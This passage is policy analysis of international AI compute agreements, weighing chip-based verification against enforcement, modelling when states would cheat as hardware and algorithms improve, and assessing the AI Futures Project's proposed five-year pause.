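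A compromised device could sign false statements, and the harm would depend on how many devices a state had compromised. A state would need thousands to train a forbidden model but might need only one to steal a model, because any device that holds the weights could release them. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a state had put 10,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. Their chance would be 63 percent with 1,000 compromised devices and 10 percent with 100. Random checks are therefore much better at preventing secret training than theft.

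### Should the chip report a breach or prevent it?

The guarantee processor could also refuse to run a forbidden job. Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement that relies on verification alone to be more stable in most circumstances, even though blocking a violation seems safer than reporting it afterward.

They value the agreement at 1 for each state and losing the race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Winning is worth W, an open race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win with probability d. Neither state gains by breaking it if

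W(1 − p)d < 1.

With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as d is below 74 percent. If the chips only report violations, the other state sees the breach and can immediately use its own chips without restriction, which keeps d fairly close to 50 percent. If the chips enforce the rules, a state might secretly unlock its own while its rival's remain restricted. Suppose d is 55 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.74 with verification and 1.15 with enforcement, so the agreement holds only with verification.

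In Gan's terms, enforcement puts the complier's restart capacity at risk. The response window starts at 12 months and must stay above 6.9 months, so a complier that needed more than about five months to free its chips could not support an agreement even at the start.

An enforcement scheme could also give a cheater power over other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme whose rules expire every few months unless the main states sign a new version. A state that had freed its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. They suggest letting a majority extend the old rules, but with only two signatories a majority means both, so either could still block the extension. If either could extend the rules alone, it could secretly keep using the old ones after agreeing to stricter ones.

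Verification also carries a risk because it leaves every chip capable of a forbidden run. If the agreement failed, both states could start racing the same day. Enforcement would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few hours, but Aarne and Petrie consider this unlikely. At the speeds assumed earlier, a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 12 days to complete a run at a hundred times the MIRI limit. That leaves enough time to respond if the chips report daily, but not if they report monthly.

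The model is somewhat too favourable to both types of agreement, as the paper partly acknowledges, because it treats losing to a human rival as no better than a catastrophe, and most governments would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, d would have to stay below 68 percent. This doesn't change the comparison between verification and enforcement, which depends on how quickly the victim can respond.

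### The people who would notice

Countries would still need spies even if chips were sealed. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres and to watch whether a rival's AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour. Petrie and colleagues also want rewards for whistleblowers. Iraq shows how valuable one insider can be. It hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

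The measures that protect secrets from foreign spies also make illegal training runs less likely to be discovered. Under the strictest rules for guarding research ideas, an engineer who sees only one component may not realise that the whole run is illegal, and an engineer who does realise it may have nobody to tell.

Suppose that 200 people understand what a secret project is doing and that each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. If the project is divided so that only 20 people understand it, the chance falls to 18 percent. In Gan's example, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance, which would take about 40 such people. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues don't. But dividing knowledge could plausibly remove enough potential informants to make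 cheating worthwhile.

A cheater would guard its secret project closely whatever the treaty allowed. Its isolated site and vetted staff would attract attention if ordinary laboratories were open, but not if every laboratory worked that way to protect its models from theft.

An honest government could also look guilty, as Iraq's did, if it barred inspectors from part of a building to protect its weights.

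### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept and, as Daley points out, did not come from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

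Daley fears that a compute agreement could get caught in a loop. A state worried about espionage restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The agreement's opponents in the other state use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, and these make the first state more worried about espionage.

More capable monitoring may make a state less willing to hand over data. An AI system that finds signs of a forbidden run in power and network records can also work out a laboratory's research schedule from them. The other side can keep the records, so the state has to consider what future systems might infer from them as well.

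Opponents of an agreement can also keep thinking of new ways a country might cheat. In the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they tended to assume that it would be easy and that nobody would notice the digging. Someone could likewise object to any compute agreement by describing a cluster that inspectors might miss.

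Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that each monitoring method should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. He also wants the two sides to test evasion methods together and agree in advance how much doubt they can tolerate. He does not estimate how strong the loop would be, and the 1987 missile treaty shows that states can stop it by settling for narrower access. But his example is an agreement to declare large training runs, which requires less of states than a ceiling. Governments would probably demand more certainty before giving up such runs altogether.

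### Declared and hidden clusters

At a declared cluster, better security probably makes inspection easier on balance, provided both sides have designed and examined the security equipment. Inspectors know where the site is and can return to check the seals. Their question is narrow, and they could use a sealed chip to answer it while learning very little else. If the host installs locks that inspectors can't examine, it protects its secrets but deprives inspectors of evidence.

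Better security is likely, however, to make hidden clusters harder to find. Inspectors would get no data from an undeclared chip without a guarantee processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to lose track of about a million existing chips of this kind. Informants and intelligence services would have to find them, and strict secrecy weakens both.

Sealed chips would help only once they had replaced most of the old stock. Even then, a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing and move them to a secret site. Chips that enforce the limit would block a forbidden run there too, which is the best argument for building enforcement into the chips. Aarne and Petrie also mention renewable licences, which would eventually expire and stop missing chips from working. But, as with joint custody of clusters, letting one government renew licences on its own would help a cheater,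 and requiring both governments to approve renewals could block an honest restart.

A treaty could get most of the benefit by applying strict security to machines and looser security to people. Weights would stay encrypted and chips sealed, while staff could travel, speak privately to inspectors and report a suspected breach without punishment. Employees who are free to talk can also give away research ideas, and sealing the hardware won't prevent that. But a whistleblower needs to reveal only that a forbidden run exists and where it is, which is much less than a rival would need to copy it.

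## How long would the effect last as hardware and algorithms improve?

The calculations so far describe the first day of an agreement. Afterwards, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less compute. A government that started a secret programme in the third year would therefore have a much greater capacity to train models than one that started in the first. An agreement that is self-enforcing at the start may stop being so later, even if both countries have complied throughout.

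### Why the response window shrinks

Gan calls this problem the agreement clock, and it is the paper's central result. In the model, installed computing power doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so a follower that began cheating after two years would do its own research four times as fast as one that began on the first day. But what it can learn from the halted leader does not grow, so its catch-up time falls by about half instead of three quarters.

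| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months until it catches the leader | Average wait for a finding, if monitoring is just enough to deter | Cost of that monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 1.80 |

At month 18.9, the response window has shrunk to the critical window of 6.89 months, and the cost of inspections reaches 1.5, the most either country will pay. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would do better by racing than by paying for inspections.

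Observers could not detect the change from the two countries' best models, because the follower is as far behind at month 24 as on the first day. A government that judges its safety by its visible lead will therefore think it has more time than it does.

A fixed deadline for detecting cheating has the same weakness. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any breach within a year, which is short enough if the follower starts cheating on the first day. If the follower instead starts at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. Negotiators would have to set a deadline that shortens as compute grows.

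Gan's pause lasts 36 months. A follower that starts after month 31.8 does not have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so the pause is vulnerable only from month 18.9 to month 31.8. A pause planned to end by about month 26 would avoid this vulnerability, because a follower that started at month 18.9 would need until then to catch up. Renewing the pause would make it vulnerable again, since the extra chips would still be there.

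### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, and restarting takes two months | 25.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
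| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has about ten times as much research compute of its own | 2.5 |
| The follower keeps pace entirely through its own research | Never |

Each month's delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, because the response window shrinks by only about one month every four months. This is a strong argument for keeping restart capacity ready throughout a pause, when staff will be tempted to leave and governments to use the chips for something else.

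Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement the most. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when the scheduled restart takes over. Matched safety research adds between six and seven months, plus about two more for each further percentage point by which it reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation. Verifying this research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the arrangement is still worthwhile if the increase is less than 27 percent.

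The last two rows show a follower that is equally far behind but depends less on copying. If diffusion supplies 41 percent of its initial progress instead of the usual 81 percent, the follower needs about 18 percent of the leader's compute to keep up, instead of 1.7 percent, and would catch a leader that halted on the first day in 7.6 months. If it copies nothing, it would catch up in 6.0 months, which is already shorter than the critical window. So if the two countries whose participation matters most are closely matched in chips, the agreement is hardest to sustain between them.

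How dangerous a race looks affects both when the agreement starts to hold and when it stops. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart is not believable at first. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, the threat is believable immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

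All these dates depend on the assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. The game covers one review period at a time, so it leaves out the reputation governments might build by complying year after year, which could make the agreement more stable. It also holds the payoffs constant, although control of AI might be worth more with 16 times as many chips in the world. The assumption that findings are true and undisputed matters more as the pause goes on, because a five-month window leaves much less time to argue over the evidence than a twelve-month one. The analysis also assumes a fixed 12-month response window for a breakout by the leader. If that window shrank with compute too, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the date would come earlier, at month 12.4.

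The model's definition of a successful breakout may matter more than any of these factors. Gan counts the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's halted frontier. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the level of top human experts first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy once it is ahead and its own research is slow. If all that counts is who reaches that level first, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and how soon it passes the halted frontier hardly matters.

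### What defences would have to add

This reference's own extension of Gan's model, in which defences hold a successful cheater to a share b of the disputed control, also applies later in the pause. The shortest response window at which the agreement holds is

18 × ln[(3.2b − 1)/1.5] months.

With b at 1, this gives 6.89 months, as before. At month 24 the window is 5.74 months, and the agreement holds if defences limit the cheater to about 96 percent of the disputed control. At month 30.6 the window is about 4.45 months, and the limit is about 91 percent.

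These reductions are small because most of the deterrence comes from the risks the cheater already faces, which are detection, a race and a catastrophe. Its gain over complying is only 0.7. Holding its share to 96 percent cuts that gain by about 0.14, or a fifth. The chance of detection needed to deter it then falls from 32 to 27 percent, which is just what the two countries can achieve at month 24. A defence would hold the cheater to about 96 percent on average if it limited the cheater to an equal share one time in twelve and failed completely the other eleven.

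That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a defence. Nobody can measure disputed control to within 4 percent, and the calculation treats governments as indifferent between a guaranteed 96 percent and a gamble that averages 96 percent. Defenders may also be unable to secure the share if the main prize is economic. And a defence deters only if the cheater believes beforehand that it will work, but a government tempted by a new model is likely to be optimistic about what the model can do.

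### How fast do algorithms improve?

Gan's timeline accounts only for chips. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a twofold to sixfold reduction each year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about sixfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. It describes this method as quite unreliable because there are so few data points.

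The next table applies some of these rates to the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column starts from the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would take about four months to complete a run at a hundred times that limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a legal 10²⁴ FLOP run could match after five years, in FLOP with today's methods | Chips needed after three years to match the 10,000-chip run |
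|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1,250 |
| 3-fold | 2 × 10²⁶ | 370 |
| 6-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ | 46 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁹ | 10 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could in five years legally train a model that would take about 240 times the limit to train today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs so far have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit meant to keep models well below the 2026 frontier would, after five years, allow models that match it.

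The same improvement lets more people break the agreement. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million, an investment on the scale of a state or a large company. The 370 chips in the second row cost about $12 million, which a criminal group or a wealthy enthusiast could afford. So small a number of chips would also be very hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even secret chip factories would eventually become feasible if the compute needed for a breach kept falling.

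Gan's game cannot model such violators, because a private group has no share in the agreement to lose and is not deterred by the threat that the United States will resume development. Defences work against groups as well as states, so they matter relatively more as the number of possible violators grows. But they would have to protect everyone all the time, and a 4 percent reduction in the prize would not deter someone who never hoped to win all of it.

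Some evidence suggests that small clusters would benefit less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the estimated progress between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. These were the switch from an older network design to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If a small cluster got only the other 12 percent, a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to about 14 percent a year. That is an extreme case, because both changes help small runs somewhat and researchers who could no longer build bigger models would have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit small ones.

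### Lower the limit or slow the research?

If training methods improve threefold a year, the MIRI draft's ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² FLOP, its present reporting threshold, in a little over four years to keep pace. The 16-chip cutoff for an unmonitored cluster would have to fall with it, to less than one chip. Inspectors would have to visit university laboratories and small companies long before then. Barnett describes the end point as a single consumer graphics card that can train a catastrophically dangerous model, when controls on compute would probably be infeasible.

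The alternative is to slow the research itself. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. If a ban slowed progress from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, the hundredfold fall would take more than eight years instead of four. Inspectors could track and interview researchers, as the MIRI draft proposes, but researchers can move to countries outside the treaty. A state that bars inspectors from its military data centres will probably also bar them from its classified research. The restrictions would also be much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

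Without them, gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. Gan's compute grows fourfold a year. If methods also improved threefold a year in universities or in countries that had not signed, the combined effect would be like compute growing twelvefold a year, or doubling every 3.3 months. That is close to the case in which compute doubles every three months and the last workable date falls to month 10.9.

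### Would defences keep up?

Defenders could keep working during a pause on training. Barnett's version of the treaty lets everyone keep using existing models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. Defenders could run those models on a growing stock of chips, which in Gan's example has 16 times its original computing power after two years. They would also know roughly what to prepare for, because the frontier would not have moved. A secret programme that started later would take less time to reach that frontier, but defenders would have had extra years to prepare for a model not much stronger than the ones they already use.

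From month 18.9 on, the required value of b falls by between 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points a month, so defences would have to improve at that pace to sustain the agreement by themselves. They might do so for a while. Utilities could replace old control systems, hospitals could fit air filters, and software companies could fix the backlog of flaws that current models can find.

The backlog of flaws is finite, though. Suppose existing models can recognise 80 percent of the flaws that a stronger model could use, and defenders fix half of the remaining recognisable flaws each year. They will have fixed 40 percent of all the flaws after one year, 60 percent after two and 70 percent after three, but they will never get beyond 80 percent. The cheater's potential research speed doubles every year with no such ceiling. Defences should therefore strengthen relative to the cheater early in a pause and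 weaken later, unless they consist mainly of physical measures that do not depend on how capable the defending model is.

Defenders could get past the ceiling with better models, and the agreement could allow some better models. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would have both countries raise the permitted level together in steps. Each step would help defenders find new flaws, but it would also give a cheater a better starting point.

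The freedom to use existing models depends on those models staying safe. If someone trains a dangerous one, Barnett expects that monitors would have to check which models chips are running as well as which they are training, down to clusters of a few chips. Inspectors could not verify that the model's owner had deleted every copy. Defenders might then have to get approval for their work, a requirement that a cheater with a hidden copy would evade.

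### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, but the United States and China delay it until 2040 and pause at about the level of top human experts. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan as slowing everything down.

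Five years is far longer than any date in Gan's tables. If Gan's equations still hold beyond the 36 months for which the paper uses them, the follower's catch-up time falls to about two months by the end of the fourth year and little more than one month near the end of the fifth. A one-month delay in restarting would then use up nearly all of that time. For the agreement to last five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the addition to the cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent. Gan's costs are not in dollars, so nobody can say whether these seemingly low costs meet that requirement.

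Defences cannot fill the gap on their own either. They can keep the agreement going until about month 38, when they would have to hold the cheater to 87.5 percent. Beyond that, the game can turn into Chicken, in which the threat to restart no longer works. For the remaining 22 months, the parties would need either another penalty or defences strong enough to hold a cheater to 78 percent.

Plan A does not quite fit Gan's example, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that both countries would send every new chip to data centres that the other can audit. A secret programme would then have only the chips it had hidden at the start. With a fixed stock of chips, Gan's follower needs about 15 months to catch up whenever it starts, so growth in the chip supply no longer shortens the delay. The growing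 stock would matter only if a government seized its own declared data centres. Its rival would notice at once, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the rival could restart.

The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander reports its calculation that a state which hid the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to turn them into a decisive advantage. Gan's formulas give a similar result. The leader takes 18 months at full speed to get from automated programming to top-expert AI, and a programme with a fixed 1.5 percent of the leader's compute would need about 21 years. With 5 percent, roughly the share of the world's chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for, it would need about 12 years.

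Those long delays assume that the hidden programme gets no improved methods from outside. If methods improved threefold a year and the programme could use them as though they were extra chips, the 21 years would shrink to less than five and the 12 years to less than four, so both would fit inside the pause. This rough calculation suggests that Plan A depends more on slowing the spread of new algorithms than on finding the last few chips. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of secret programmes a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions.

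Training on scattered consumer devices shows how quickly such estimates could become outdated. The largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. No government could secretly use that many. If new training methods cut the number needed by two-thirds each year, then after five years the same model would take between one device in 2,400 and one in 4,900, provided those methods worked over slow connections.

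Readers of the AI Futures Project's Plan A disagree about whether it does enough to slow algorithmic progress. In the online discussion of its announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for AI researchers, penalties for spreading what they learned, and American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn of any such method, and each could use it without the other knowing. The project replied that Plan A already makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

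Another participant preferred to cut the supply of chips instead and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would slow Gan's clock directly, including for a government that seized its own data centres. It would also leave defenders with fewer chips and remove most of the economic growth that Plan A offers as a reason to sign.
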